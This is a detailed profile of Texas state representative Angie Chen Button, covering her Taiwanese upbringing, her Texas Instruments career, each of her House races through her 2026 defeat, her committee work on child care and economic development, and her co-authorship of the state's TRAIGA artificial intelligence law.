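# Angie Chen Button: Career and Public Record of a Texas State Representative

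## Who is Angie Chen Button, and how did she reach the Texas House?

Angie Chen Button is a Taiwanese-born accountant and Republican politician who has represented House District 112, a seat in the suburbs northeast of Dallas, in the Texas House of Representatives since January 2009. She worked for the chipmaker Texas Instruments before taking office and for some years while in office. She won nine terms in a row. In November 2026 she lost to the Democrat Zach Herbert in an election that also gave Democrats control of the chamber for the first time in over twenty years, as Montoya Coggins reported in *A Flip In The Texas House* (2026). She remains in office until her term ends on January 12, 2027.

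### How the Texas House works

Angie Chen Button won her first election to the Texas House in November 2008 and took office on January 13, 2009. The House, one of the Legislature's two chambers, has 150 members. Voters fill every seat in November of even-numbered years, and the winners take office the following January. KERA News (2024) gives 2008 as the year Button was first elected, while Texas Policy Research's *State Rep. Angie Chen Button* lists "First Elected: 2009," which is the year she was sworn in.

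The Legislature meets in regular session for at most 140 days, starting in January of odd-numbered years. Members then go home for about a year and a half unless the governor calls a special session. They are expected to have other income. Ballotpedia's *Angie Chen Button* lists the pay as $7,200 a year plus $221 a day in expenses.

At the start of each regular session, House members elect a Speaker, who appoints the committee chairs and sends each bill to a committee. The chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, and many bills never get one and die there without a vote. If the committee approves a bill, a separate Calendars Committee decides whether and when it reaches the full House. The Senate then follows a similar process. Once both chambers agree on one text, the governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Between sessions, the Speaker can assign committees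 subjects to study, known as interim charges. A chair therefore has far more say over a bill than an ordinary member, and Button held chairmanships under three Speakers.

### From Taipei to Texas Instruments

Button's parents fled mainland China for Taiwan when the Communists took power. They were escaping persecution for their Christian faith, according to Angie Chen Button's *Meet Angie*, the biography on her campaign website. She was born in Taipei on February 9, 1954, and grew up in a family of seven that shared about 300 square feet of bamboo and mud. Her official House biography, which Texas Policy Research reproduces, describes a one-room hut with no kitchen and no running water. These details rest on her own telling, and she made them a large part of how she introduced herself to voters. (One magazine report from 2008 gives her birthplace as China, which looks like a confusion of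 her parents' history with hers.)

She earned a bachelor's degree in accounting at National Taiwan University, according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Angie Button*, and moved to Texas at 24 for graduate school at the University of Texas at Dallas. Her age puts the move in 1978 or very early 1979.

Button probably immigrated alone, as a single student. Isaac Yu, who interviewed her for The Texas Tribune in 2024, wrote that she came at 24 for graduate school, and Mann (2008), in the *Texas Observer*, wrote that she came on a student visa. Mann got her birthplace wrong, so the visa is not certain, but it fits the other details. She met her husband, Darcy, after she arrived, when she was already a graduate student. WFAA, a Dallas television station, reported in 2022 that she had immigrated with her family, which is probably a mistake.

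Sources describe her graduate degrees differently. The official biography lists two master's degrees, in public finance and in management sciences. Texas Scorecard lists a Master of Science and a Master of Arts, both from UT Dallas, but doesn't give their subjects. The campaign biography mentions only a Master of Science in Management and Administrative Sciences. These accounts are consistent if the Master of Science is the management degree and the Master of Arts is in public finance. Ballotpedia seems to have combined the two into a single degree in "Public Finance/Management Services", and it lists her bachelor's degree as also being from UT Dallas.

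Button joined Texas Instruments in 1981 as an auditor and later became an international marketing manager, selling American-made products overseas. She is also a certified public accountant (CPA), though her biographies do not give the year she earned the license.

Button's campaign biography says she worked at Texas Instruments for 35 years. Since she started in 1981, she would have left in about 2016. WFAA's report on the 2024 election placed all 35 years before she won her seat in 2008, but that can't be right, because she would have had to start in 1973, at 19, while she was still in Taiwan. Texas Scorecard and Ballotpedia describe her job there in the present tense, probably because nobody has updated the entries. If 2016 is roughly correct, Button still worked for Texas Instruments during about her first seven years in the House.

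She came to politics through appointed boards and business groups. Her most substantial post was on the board of Dallas Area Rapid Transit (DART), the public agency that runs buses and light rail in Dallas and a dozen nearby cities. City councils appoint the board's members, who set policy and approve the budget. Her biographies don't give a start date, but she was on the board in April 2008, and her official biography lists the post among those she held before her election. That spring, a local blogger complained in *Dunning vs Chen Button* (2008) that the board had recently failed to catch a billion-dollar shortfall in its budget.

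She also sat on the executive committee of the Dallas Regional Mobility Coalition, another transportation group, and was the first woman to chair the Greater Dallas Asian American Chamber. By 2008 she had received several civic awards, including one from Southern Methodist University in 2006 for helping other women, but she had never held elected office.

### The 2008 race

Fred Hill, a Republican whom Mann called a moderate, had held District 112 since 1989. In 2007 he was planning to retire, and Florence Shapiro, a state senator who was very influential among local Republicans, called Button and asked her to run. Button told The Texas Tribune that she laughed and asked whether the region was ready for "an Asian American woman with funny English".

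A less flattering account of how the race began involves Randy Dunning, a software engineer and former Garland city councilman who was also running. According to Larry Jeffus, a Garland councilman and no friend of Dunning's, Dunning had first asked Button to be his campaign treasurer, but she decided to run herself. Jeffus is quoted in the Dallas Observer's *Popular Conservative Texas House Candidate Dunning Has Some Republicans Worried*. Both accounts could easily be true.

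Despite Shapiro's call, Button shared the establishment's support with Jim Shepherd, a Richardson lawyer with 16 years in local politics. Hill and *The Dallas Morning News* endorsed Shepherd, but he entered the race only in late January, when Dunning was already collecting endorsements from conservative groups such as the Texas Eagle Forum and from Tom Pauken, a former state party chairman.

In the Republican primary on March 4, 2008, Button came first with 4,136 votes (37.9 percent), Dunning second with 3,816 (35.0 percent) and Shepherd third with 2,953 (27.1 percent), according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2008). Those figures are unofficial, and a later compilation gives each candidate two more votes. Almost all of Button's 320-vote lead over Dunning came from early voting, where she was ahead by 304.

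No candidate won a majority, so the top two went to a runoff on April 8, and Button's victory was far from certain. Riley's *Texas Primary Runoff Results 1992-2008* covers every Texas House primary of that period with at least three candidates. Leaders who had taken less than 40 percent in the first round won only about 60 percent of their runoffs. Runoffs also draw the most committed party voters, and Dunning was pitching himself to them as the true conservative.

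The two candidates came from different wings of the party. Business conservatives backed Button, and her biggest contributors, according to *Dunning vs Chen Button*, were Tom Engibous, a former chairman of Texas Instruments, and Keh Shew Lu, a former senior vice president there. But the same blogger, who disliked both candidates, thought they were running on much the same platform on immigration, abortion and gay rights. Mann considered Button the more moderate choice.

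The runoff centered on character and party loyalty. Dunning sent mailers pointing out that Button had given money to five Democrats since 1995. Button acknowledged the donations but said they totaled less than $5,000 and that each went to someone she had worked with on nonpartisan issues related to race. The recipients included Regina Montoya Coggins, with whom she had worked on a hate crime bill, and Royce West, her partner on scholarships for inner-city students.

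Button criticized Dunning's record on the Garland council. Her campaign cited his quarrels with colleagues, and she argued that he could not work with other people. The Dallas Observer reported that none of his former council colleagues had endorsed him. He had once worn a bulletproof vest to a council meeting to needle another member. Button also criticized him for taking part in two decisions to raise property taxes.

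The candidates said less about what they would do in office. Button named property appraisal reform and transportation funding as priorities but took few firm positions on them, as McCain reported in *Button wins GOP primary runoff to succeed Hill* (2008). She argued that her decades of working with community leaders, regional boards and chambers of commerce would help her build agreement. Dunning answered that an elected councilman had more experience representing people than an appointed transit board member. Together they spent roughly $600,000 on the month-long runoff campaign, and Button put in more than $300,000 of her own money.

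She won by 371 votes, 3,103 to 2,732 (53.2 percent to 46.8), according to Riley's compilation. Only 5,835 people voted, a little over half as many as in March. Republicans had held the seat for almost twenty years, so this vote came close to deciding who would fill it.

Democrats had been gaining ground in the area, and Button expected a tough race in November. Her opponent was Sandra VuLe, a 38-year-old Dallas attorney who had come to the United States at six, when her family fled Vietnam in 1975. VuLe campaigned mainly on public education. She wanted to raise teachers' pay and opposed vouchers, which let families spend public money on private schools. Button had expressed support for vouchers in the past, and the issue was still contested in her campaigns sixteen years later.

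The race was the first for the Texas Legislature in which both major parties nominated Asian Americans, according to The Texas Tribune. Mann put the Asian American share of the district at 12 percent or more, and the share of all minorities at 35 percent.

VuLe raised far less money than Button. She told Mann in the spring that she would need at least $300,000, but she raised $140,662. Button raised $886,767 over the whole campaign, according to Ballotpedia, though that total may include some of the money she lent her own campaign.

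Ballotpedia reports that Button won on November 4, 2008, with 30,998 votes (56.1 percent), to 21,919 (39.6 percent) for VuLe and 2,372 (4.3 percent) for the Libertarian, Philip White. The Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2008) for the general election, an unofficial count printed on November 20, lists slightly fewer votes for all three but nearly the same percentages.

Button won by sixteen points on a night when other Republicans in Dallas County lost or barely led. Tony Goolsby, the incumbent in District 102, lost his seat. The party also lost District 101, where its nominee had beaten the sitting Republican in the primary. In District 105, the Republican incumbent, Linda Harper-Brown, led by 25 votes in the same unofficial count. Republicans kept their House majority, and Button joined it in January 2009 as the only Asian American woman in the Legislature.

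## How did she hold a competitive district, and how did she lose it?

Button's seat was safe for most of her first decade in office. After her first race in 2008, no Democrat ran against her again until 2016, when she beat Jack Blackshear by 14 points. She won narrowly in 2018 and by a much smaller margin in 2020. She then won twice fairly comfortably on a redrawn map before losing clearly. The vote counts below run through 2024 and come from Ballotpedia.

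| Year | Opponent | Button's votes | Opponent's votes | Button's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Troy Camplin (Libertarian) | 22,206 | 4,478 | 66.4 points |
| 2012 | None | – | – | – |
| 2014 | Michael Binkley (Libertarian) | 19,131 | 4,305 | 63.3 points |
| 2016 | Jack Blackshear (Democrat) | 31,234 | 23,351 | 14.4 points |
| 2018 | Brandy Chambers (Democrat) | 27,126 | 26,016 | 2.1 points |
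| 2020 | Brandy Chambers (Democrat) | 33,759 | 33,537 | 0.3 points |
| 2022 | Elva Curl (Democrat) | 37,566 | 30,946 | 9.7 points |
| 2024 | Averie Bishop (Democrat) | 47,456 | 40,645 | 7.7 points |
| 2026 | Zach Herbert (Democrat) | – | – | Lost by about 8 points |

Her fundraising rose with the risk of losing her seat. She raised $136,128 for the 2010 election, $564,199 for 2018 and more than $2.5 million for 2020. The total fell by more than half in 2022, then reached $2.8 million in 2024.

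### The 222-vote win

Button kept her seat by 1,110 votes in 2018. Texas still had straight-ticket voting, which let people choose every candidate of one party with a single mark, and two-thirds of the state's voters used it that year. Beto O'Rourke, the Democrat running for the U.S. Senate, drew many new voters to the polls, which hurt Republicans further down the ballot. The Texas Tribune (2018) reported that Republicans lost twelve seats in the Texas House, many in the Dallas area. Dallas County Republican chair Missy Shorey blamed straight-ticket voting.

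The Legislature had already voted in 2017 to abolish straight-ticket voting, starting with the 2020 election. Chambers ran again that year, and Button beat her by 222 votes, 33,759 to 33,537. Shane Newsom, a Libertarian, received 1,719 votes, nearly eight times the margin. Chambers conceded without asking for a recount.

On the same ballots, Joe Biden carried the district by about nine points. Split-ticket voting, in which a person votes for different parties for different offices, explains the difference between the two results. Each person who voted for both Biden and Button shifted the gap between the races by two votes, so roughly 3,200 such voters among the 69,015 in Button's race would account for it. The true number could be higher or lower, since some people skip the lower races or vote Libertarian.

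Those people were probably voting both for Button and against Donald Trump, but Trump clearly mattered. He won Texas by 5.8 points that year, while every other Republican running statewide won by 8 to 11 (Ramsey, 2020, *Texans in many border counties voted for Donald Trump*). Morgan Meyer, the only other Republican House member left in Dallas County, won by 1,634 votes in a district that Biden carried by 14 points, so he outran Trump by even more than Button did. Dennis Bonnen, then the Speaker, had already said of Trump in a secretly recorded conversation in 2019, "He's killing us in urban-suburban districts."

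The Texas Tribune's *How split-ticket voting might have saved two Republican Texas lawmakers* (2020) also considered whether the end of straight-ticket voting had helped. Ron Simmons, the former Republican representative who carried the bill to abolish it, argued that the change let Button and Meyer make their own case to voters and rely less on the name at the top of the ticket. The effect is hard to measure because election returns don't show how many ticket-splitters would have split anyway, or how many people who voted only for president would have used the straight-ticket option if they'd had it. But Button won by only a few hundred votes in a district that favored Biden by nine points, so straight-ticket voting would probably have given Chambers the seat.

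### New lines for 2022

The Legislature redraws its own districts after each census, and in 2021 Republicans controlled both chambers. They redrew District 112 so that Biden would have narrowly lost it. He had won the old district by nine points but would have lost the new one by about one, The Texas Tribune reported in 2024.

Button's margin grew by almost the same amount, from 0.3 points in 2020 to 9.7 in 2022, so the new map could explain her whole improvement. Her opponent, Elva Curl, had worked for the City of Dallas in public works, aviation and the city manager's office, and campaigned for more affordable health care. Button's issues, according to WFAA, included more money for schools, funding for women's health care and a ban on teaching critical race theory, an academic approach to studying racism that Republicans were trying to keep out of classrooms.

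Button may still have run ahead of her party in 2022. Governor Greg Abbott won statewide by 11 points and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick by 10, according to *Results of key Texas races in the November 2022 election*, published by ATPE, a Texas teachers' association. Button's 9.7-point margin was smaller than both, but her district was less Republican than the state, by about five points in the 2020 presidential vote under the new district lines. If that gap was the same in 2022, Abbott would have carried District 112 by about six points, three or four fewer than Button. This is a rough estimate, since the gap changes from one election to the next.

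### The 2024 race against Averie Bishop

Button's opponent, Averie Bishop, was 28 and had been the first Asian American Miss Texas. Her mother had left poverty in the Philippines and worked as a maid in Texas. Bishop had a law degree, worked full-time as an IT consultant, and documented the campaign for her 800,000 TikTok followers. Their race was the second for the Texas Legislature between two Asian American nominees, after Button's 2008 race.

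Bishop campaigned mainly on public education. She had worked as a substitute teacher in two of the district's elementary schools, and she pointed out that Richardson's school system was closing four campuses as part of deep budget cuts. She opposed school vouchers, wanted to overturn the state's abortion ban and called Button's record "anti-woman". Button ran on support for small businesses, working with Democrats, and bills she had passed, such as one creating workforce grants.

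Vouchers were the most important issue in the race because the result could affect whether the Legislature passed them. In 2023, a coalition of Democrats and Republicans blocked Abbott's voucher plan. Rice reports in *Texas Rep. Button elected to ninth term, beating challenger Bishop* that Button was one of 63 Republicans who voted to keep the plan in that year's education bill. In the 2024 primary, Abbott endorsed her and other incumbents who had backed him on vouchers. He said after the primaries that he had the votes to pass his plan as long as allies like her kept their seats, and he campaigned for her in Garland days before the election.

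Button replied that vouchers would help students with special needs and that competition would push public schools to improve. She also said she had consistently voted to give public schools more money. She noted that the 2023 bill had included a raise for teachers, which died once the House stripped out the vouchers. That is true, but she did not mention that the raise died because Abbott had said he would not sign an education bill without vouchers.

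Bishop attacked her over the 2021 law that lets Texans carry a handgun without a permit. Button had voted "present", taking no position. She told The Texas Tribune that she supported permitless carry but had wanted the Legislature to close some background-check loopholes first. Cal Jillson, a political scientist at Southern Methodist University, thought this sort of caution was part of her skill, "knowing when to keep her head down" in a swing district. She had taken a clear position on abortion, voting in 2021 for the law that banned it once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Tribune quoted no reply from her on that vote.

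Bishop also said Button's record was "against her own people", and Bishop's campaign accused Republicans of pushing bills that unfairly targeted people of color. One example was a 2023 Senate bill to stop citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from buying land in Texas. Button had responded with a narrower bill aimed at foreign governments, and the Senate bill never reached a vote in the House.

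Button mostly avoided attacking Bishop and talked about their difference in temperament. "I am full of gratitude, and she seems full of anger," she said. Bishop called her anger an asset that matched the mood of her generation.

Each candidate raised about $200,000 in the quarter before the July filings, but Button had $740,000 in the bank to Bishop's $100,000. She won by 7.7 points. Democrats had hoped to flip at least two or three Republican seats that year, but the Texas Observer reported that they failed in Dallas, San Antonio and Cameron County and lost two open seats of their own.

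Button looks like an exceptional candidate when this win is compared with other Republicans' results in the district. Trump carried it by 3.4 points and Senator Ted Cruz lost it by 2.4, according to the Texas Legislative Council's *District Election Report* (2025). Michelle Davis, who writes a Democratic newsletter, compared Button's result with Trump's and concluded that she was a strong incumbent (*Meet The Candidates*, 2026).

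Button's result looks more typical beside the rest of the ballot. Seven other Republicans ran for seats on statewide courts and the state's energy regulator, and six of them carried the district by more than she did. Their margins ranged from 6.8 to 9.6 points. The party's three candidates for the U.S. House, each running in a different part of the district, together led by 6.3. Most ticket-splitters in 2024 therefore seem to have been regular Republican voters who disliked Trump or Cruz, and few seem to have needed Button in particular to bring them back to the party. Her result was still better than this comparison suggests, because Bishop was almost certainly better known in the district than the Democrats running for judge.

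### The 2026 defeat

Button easily won the Republican primary in March 2026, taking 11,733 votes, or 71.6 percent, against three opponents, according to Branch Politics' *Texas State Representative, District 112, Republican Primary*. Chad Carnahan came second with 13.8 percent, down from 28 percent two years earlier, when he was her only challenger.

Her Democratic opponent, Zach Herbert, was a Dallas-born lawyer who served in the Marine Corps from 2010 to 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Zach Herbert*. He defended Marines and sailors in military courts and later opened a personal injury firm. He supported Medicaid expansion, a higher minimum wage and abortion rights, and wanted the state to stop overruling city governments. The national committee that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures made the district one of its targets.

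Herbert won by about eight points on November 3. Button had won by almost that much in 2024, so the margin moved by nearly 16 points in two years.

Most of Texas moved the same way. Voters removed both Abbott and Patrick, and Democrats took the Texas House. Democrats had held 62 seats before the election and needed 14 more for a majority, according to Downey (2026) in *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*. By the next afternoon, the Associated Press had called 11 Republican seats for them, Republican incumbents had conceded three more, and Democrats led in at least seven others, for a provisional count of 83 to 67. Later tallies gave Democrats 83 or 84 seats, with one still unsettled. Republicans kept the state Senate, Evans (2026) reported in *Texas election results*.

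Drusch (2026) wrote in *Democrats say they’ve flipped the Texas House* that winning the chamber had seemed out of reach before election night. In October, Christina Morales, who led the House Democrats' campaign committee, had given a "conservative estimate" of five to eight seats.

Button's loss was not unusual that night. Democrats also won a San Antonio district that had last elected a Democrat in 1981 (Garcia and Drusch, 2026, *In blue wave, Democrats flip Northside Texas House seat*). In Fort Worth, a retired French teacher beat a Republican incumbent by more than eight points (Davis, 2026, *Red To Blue*). *Five major takeaways from Texas' 2026 midterm election results* (Ardary and Kite, 2026) describes Democratic gains across the Dallas suburbs and in counties along the border.

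Button may have done better than a typical Republican would have in her district. Across Texas, Democratic candidates for the U.S. House won 52.6 percent of the vote to the Republicans' 46.9, after losing by about 18 points in 2024, a swing of roughly 24 points compared with 16 in her race. The comparison is loose because the Legislature redrew the congressional map in 2025, some congressional candidates have no major-party opponent, and some parts of the state swung much more than others. Still, it counts against the idea that voters in District 112 rejected her personally.

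Vouchers are the most likely local cause of Button's defeat, but there is no sign that their effect was large enough to decide the race. In 2025 Button voted for Senate Bill 2, which set aside $1 billion for private school tuition, and Davis argued that the vote proved she was no moderate. Davis made that argument in August, before anyone had voted, so it isn't evidence of why people voted as they did in November. After the election Davis wrote that Herbert's campaign had "relied more on character than positions," which doesn't make the race sound like a referendum on one bill. Some voters surely did hold vouchers against Button, but the issue would have decided the race only if it had lost her about eight points on top of the statewide swing.

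## What did she do as a committee chair?

Button chaired a House committee in every Legislature from 2013 on, and most of her committees dealt with business, trade and jobs. Her best-known work as chair is a pair of child care laws from 2021. One made day cares that take state subsidies join a quality rating system; a Democrat was its lead author and Button was a joint author. Button was the lead author of the other, which changed who does the rating.

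### Her committees

Button first chaired a select committee, a temporary committee that the House sets up to study a single subject. LegiPlex, a site that tracks state legislatures, lists her as chair in the 2013 Legislature, and the subject was the incentives Texas offers to companies. She later chaired standing committees, which hear bills.

| Regular session | Committee she chaired | Main subjects |
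|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Economic Development Incentives (select) | State incentives for business |
| 2015 and 2017 | Economic and Small Business Development | Economic growth, small business, job creation |
| 2019 | Urban Affairs | Urban development, housing, community services |
| 2021 and 2023 | International Relations and Economic Development | Foreign trade, economic development, the state workforce agency |
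| 2025 | Trade, Workforce and Economic Development | Commerce, trade, job training, labor relations, consumer protection |

LegiPlex's *House Urban Affairs Committee* lists the 2019 post, and the Texas House of Representatives' *Committee Assignment by Member Name* lists the 2025 post. The House replaced the International Relations and Economic Development Committee in 2025, but some online profiles still give it as her current committee.

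The Texas Tribune wrote in 2024 that Button was the first woman to chair several House committees. She has served as chair under four Speakers: Joe Straus, Dennis Bonnen, Dade Phelan and Dustin Burrows, who became Speaker in 2025.

Her 2025 committee had six Republicans and five Democrats. It met 18 times, received 396 bills and approved 139 of them, according to Texas Policy Research's *House Committee on Trade, Workforce and Economic Development*. Few of the other 257 could have advanced without Button's agreement to hold a hearing, but she did not block all of them herself, since representatives often abandon their own bills or pursue a matching one from the Senate.

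Her vice chair was James Talarico, an Austin Democrat who had worked with her on child care four years earlier. Republicans chaired every standing committee that year, so vice chair was the highest committee post open to him. Democrats could still lead subcommittees, and Texas Policy Research's *Texas House Committee Assignments for 89th Legislative Session Announced* shows that Democrat Oscar Longoria led the workforce subcommittee under Button.

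Button was also an ordinary member of two committees in 2025, Ways and Means and House Administration. Ways and Means, where she had served in the previous Legislature, handles tax bills. She sat on its subcommittee on property tax appraisals, a subject she had named as a priority in her first campaign. House Administration oversees the chamber's operations, such as its staff and offices.

### The 2021 child care laws

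Texas helps low-income working parents pay for child care, mostly with federal money. The Texas Workforce Commission, the state agency for jobs and training, passes the money to 28 local boards, which run the program. The state also had a quality rating system for day cares, Texas Rising Star, but providers could take the subsidies without joining it.

About 23 percent of subsidized providers had joined the quality rating system in 2019, according to Children at Risk's *HB 2607 (Talarico I Button) & SB 2087 (Lucio)* (2021), a brief from an advocacy group that wanted to make the rating compulsory. Those providers served about 56,000 of the 136,000 children in the program, or 41 percent, so the system covered a larger share of children than of providers. Still, the state was paying for the care of some 80,000 children without rating its quality.

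On March 24, 2021, Button's committee held a hearing on a group of child care bills. One was House Bill 2607, which had reached the committee a week before. Talarico was its lead author, and Button and Ina Minjarez, a San Antonio Democrat, were joint authors.

The bill made the rating mandatory for any provider that took subsidies. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* explains that the bill changed the state code's description of Texas Rising Star from a "voluntary quality-based" system to a "quality-based" one. The bill also created an entry-level rating so that providers would not have to meet the full standard at once. A day care that met certain minimum standards could start at that level and get technical help, but it could stay there only for a limited time and would not receive the higher payments that went to better-rated providers.

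Nobody testified against the bill, but it had critics. The House Research Organization, which summarizes bills for House members, reported their arguments in *Requiring subsidized child care providers participate in Texas Rising Star* (2021). The critics argued that subsidies did not cover the full cost of care and that federal funding varied from year to year. They warned that some providers might respond to a new requirement by turning subsidized children away, and that even more might do so if the state also had to cut the higher payments for rated providers.

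Supporters answered that the state could not tell whether it was spending public money well on providers it had never rated. They also expected "a steady source" of federal money from the American Rescue Plan Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2021. This second argument was weaker because the new requirement was permanent and would outlast the relief money.

Button's committee approved the bill 6 to 0, with three members absent. The full House passed it 88 to 58. Democrats held 67 seats, so at least 21 Republicans must have voted for it, but most of the opposition probably came from Button's own party. Texas Action, an advocacy group that publishes recommendations on bills, had rated it negatively. The Senate passed an amended version 26 to 5, and Abbott signed it on June 18, according to LegiScan's *TX HB2607*.

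Button's own bill, House Bill 1792, was less contentious. Each of the 28 local boards had to supply a specialist to evaluate providers for Texas Rising Star, and expectations could differ between regions. The bill required the Workforce Commission to choose one organization, through competitive bidding, to manage a statewide roster of assessors. House Research Organization's *Requiring TWC to select an entity to assess quality of child-care providers* (2021) lists no objections. LegiScan's *TX HB1792* records that the bill passed the House 149 to 0 and the Senate 31 to 0, and became law on June 4.

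The bill was part of the Workforce Commission's own agenda for the session, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis, so the idea was not originally Button's. Agencies often need a legislator to sponsor their proposals, and the chair of the committee overseeing the agency is an obvious choice.

The two laws worked together because making the rating compulsory gave the state far more providers to assess and a stronger reason to assess them consistently. House Bill 2607 changed more. Texans Care for Children's *Review of Early Education Policy Progress During the 2021 Texas Legislative Session* (2021) called it the most significant child care bill to pass and credited it to Talarico and its Senate sponsor, Eddie Lucio Jr. The group, which had lobbied for the bills, credited Button with chairing the hearing. It described the hearing as a "launching pad" for wider attention to child care.

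Several other bills from the hearing became law in some form. Senfronia Thompson, a Houston Democrat, passed a bill ordering a plan to improve the pay and training of child care workers. The Senate version of a proposal on payment rates for infant and toddler care also passed. But a bill by Ramon Romero to increase the supply of child care through contracts died, even though Button supported it and her committee approved it unanimously.

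Texas Monthly put Button on its 2021 list of best legislators for her work on child care funding, though neither of these laws provided any money. In its *Fiscal Note, 87th Legislative Regular Session* (2021), the Legislative Budget Board expected House Bill 1792 to cost the state nothing, and House Bill 2607 made no appropriation. The large new sums came from federal relief, of which the Texas Workforce Commission approved $3.45 billion for child care programs between October 2021 and February 2022. Button's more important contribution was to the conditions attached to the regular subsidies.

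The critics' worst fear doesn't seem to have come true. The program served about 150,000 children in 2025, Texans Care for Children (2025) reported, compared with 136,000 in 2019. That doesn't rule out that the requirement reduced the number of places, because funding also changed and some providers may have left while others expanded. Nearly as many children were on the waiting list as in the program, so any lost places would have mattered.

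In 2025 the Legislature added $100 million to the program over two years. That is about $50 million a year, compared with the $1.4 billion the Texas Workforce Commission (2026) allocated to local boards for fiscal 2026. Texans Care for Children credited the increase to Armando Walle, a Houston Democrat, working with Burrows and the two chambers' budget chairs. Button had a smaller part in that year's child care legislation. She was one of three House sponsors of a Senate bill on the Workforce Commission's duties and, according to FastDemocracy's roll call, voted for House Bill 2294, which changed payment rates for rated providers.

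### Business, jobs and insurance

Button's main economic development law came in 2015, after she chaired the select committee on incentives. The Texas Tribune's *Rep. Angie Chen Button* lists it as House Bill 26. The law created an Economic Incentive Oversight Board and changed how the state ran the Texas Enterprise Fund, which governors use to offer companies cash for bringing jobs to Texas.

The law also abolished the Texas Emerging Technology Fund, which had invested public money in young technology companies, and set up a university research initiative under the governor. It was a compromise between people who wanted incentives and people who distrusted them. It added oversight but left the state paying companies to come, which would not satisfy anyone who opposed such payments on principle.

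Her other measures that session were more modest. One dealt with removing a tenant's belongings after an eviction, and another made the cowboy hat the official State Hat of Texas.

In her 2024 campaign, Button cited both the workforce grants law and a law requiring insurers to cover fertility preservation for young people with cancer. The second law had little to do with her committees. Cancer treatment can leave patients infertile, and freezing eggs or sperm beforehand is expensive.

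Her campaign's *Issues* page also makes a much larger claim, that she saved small businesses "hundreds of millions of dollars" during the pandemic by keeping unemployment insurance rates down. Employers pay for that insurance through a tax that can rise after mass layoffs, so the savings could plausibly be that large. Her committee also oversaw the Workforce Commission, which runs the system. But the page does not name a bill or explain the figure, and any change in the law would have needed approval from both chambers and the governor. It is safer to credit her with a part in the effort than with the whole amount.

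### Taiwan and foreign land ownership

In July 2024 Button joined an economic delegation to Taiwan led by Governor Abbott. The group met President Lai Ching-te, and Abbott opened a state office in Taipei to promote business between Texas and Taiwan. Button was a natural choice for the trip, since she was born in Taipei, had sold Texas Instruments products overseas and chaired the House committee responsible for economic development and international relations.

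She probably had a limited part in the results. Abbott led the trip, and opening the office was his administration's project. A committee chair can add to a delegation's standing and help with any legislation that follows, but does not run the state's trade policy.

Button had more direct influence over how Texas treated foreign buyers of land. Republican Lois Kolkhorst's 2023 Senate bill against buyers from China and three other countries would have affected immigrants as well as people living abroad. Button's narrower bill addressed the security concern without barring people because of their citizenship. At the time of the 2024 election, she and the Houston Democrat Gene Wu also co-chaired the AAPI Caucus, a voluntary group of Asian American and Pacific Islander legislators with no formal power over bills.

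Texas Monthly again named her one of the best legislators in 2023, partly for this work. The magazine called her a "voice of reason" amid Republican bills aimed at people and entities from the four countries, according to the Dallas Observer (2023).

### Two ways of grading her

Chris Hooks, a senior editor at Texas Monthly, told Texas Standard that the magazine's 2021 list of best legislators included people whose policies the staff might not like, and that the magazine tried to reward members who "helped to try to bring people together". *Ashby Named to Best Legislator List by Texas Monthly* (Johnson, 2021) gives all ten names. Three of them, Button, Talarico and Thompson, were lead authors of child care bills from the March hearing, which suggests that the package impressed the magazine as a joint effort. The lists are still one publication's opinion, which can change quickly, as it did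 when Burrows went from among the best in 2021 to among the worst in 2023.

Texans for Fiscal Responsibility, which grades legislators on fiscal conservatism, gave Button an F for 2023 and an F for her career. Her 2023 score of 36 tied her with Morgan Meyer among the lowest-scoring House Republicans. In the Senate, the lowest-scoring Republicans got scores in the mid-50s, and the lowest-scoring Democrats got 16 or 17.

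Both grades could be fair. Button tended to look for bills that could win votes from both parties, and many of those expanded programs or added requirements that a strict fiscal conservative would oppose. She told The Texas Tribune that she rarely gave speeches on the House floor and preferred to "walk the floor, get your votes" by talking with members. She also broke with many conservatives in 2023 by voting to impeach Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general. But she supported Abbott on vouchers, his top priority, and avoided the primary defeats that many of her Republican colleagues suffered in 2024.

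## What is her record on technology and artificial intelligence?

Button was one of five authors of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), the main AI law Texas passed while she was in office. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, filed the bill and led the effort to pass it. Button's part was probably small. Her other technology bills dealt mostly with research, innovation and trade secrets. She doesn't seem to have made any prominent public statement about AI.

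### How Texas arrived at TRAIGA

Texas began by studying how its own government used AI. A 2023 law created an advisory council to examine state agencies' AI systems and whether they infringed on people's rights. Agencies had to report their AI activities to the council by mid-2024, and the council disbanded after delivering its own report that December. Meanwhile, a House select committee recommended yearly audits of agencies' AI systems, training for state employees, and a "sandbox" in which companies could test AI products with some state rules suspended. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* traces TRAIGA's sandbox to that recommendation.

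Capriglione's first attempt to regulate private companies, House Bill 1709, was much broader than the law that passed. It followed the European Union's AI Act and would have regulated AI in health care, employment and finance. Capriglione's early draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, covered businesses and state agencies. The technology industry called the bill too broad and burdensome, and it never reached a House committee.

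Capriglione filed a narrower version, House Bill 149, on March 14, 2025. Its disclosure rules are largely limited to AI that government agencies develop or use, and TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) describes its main provisions the same way. But several of the bans in the final law also apply to private companies. More importantly, House Bill 149 mostly bans particular harmful uses of AI, whereas the earlier bill would have regulated whole industries.

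The bill went to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, so Button did not chair its hearings. That committee unanimously approved a rewritten version, according to TCJL's *AI regulatory legislation clears House committee*. The House gave the bill preliminary approval on April 22 by 137 to 10 and passed it the next day by 146 to 3. The Senate passed an amended version 31 to 0 on May 23. The House accepted the Senate's changes a week later by 121 to 17, and Abbott signed the bill on June 22, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149*.

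When Abbott signed TRAIGA, he did not know whether Texas would be able to enforce it. Congress was considering a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored the ban could have lost federal money. In a message printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect that money if the ban passed. Congress dropped the ban from the bill, and TRAIGA took effect on January 1, 2026.

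### What the law does

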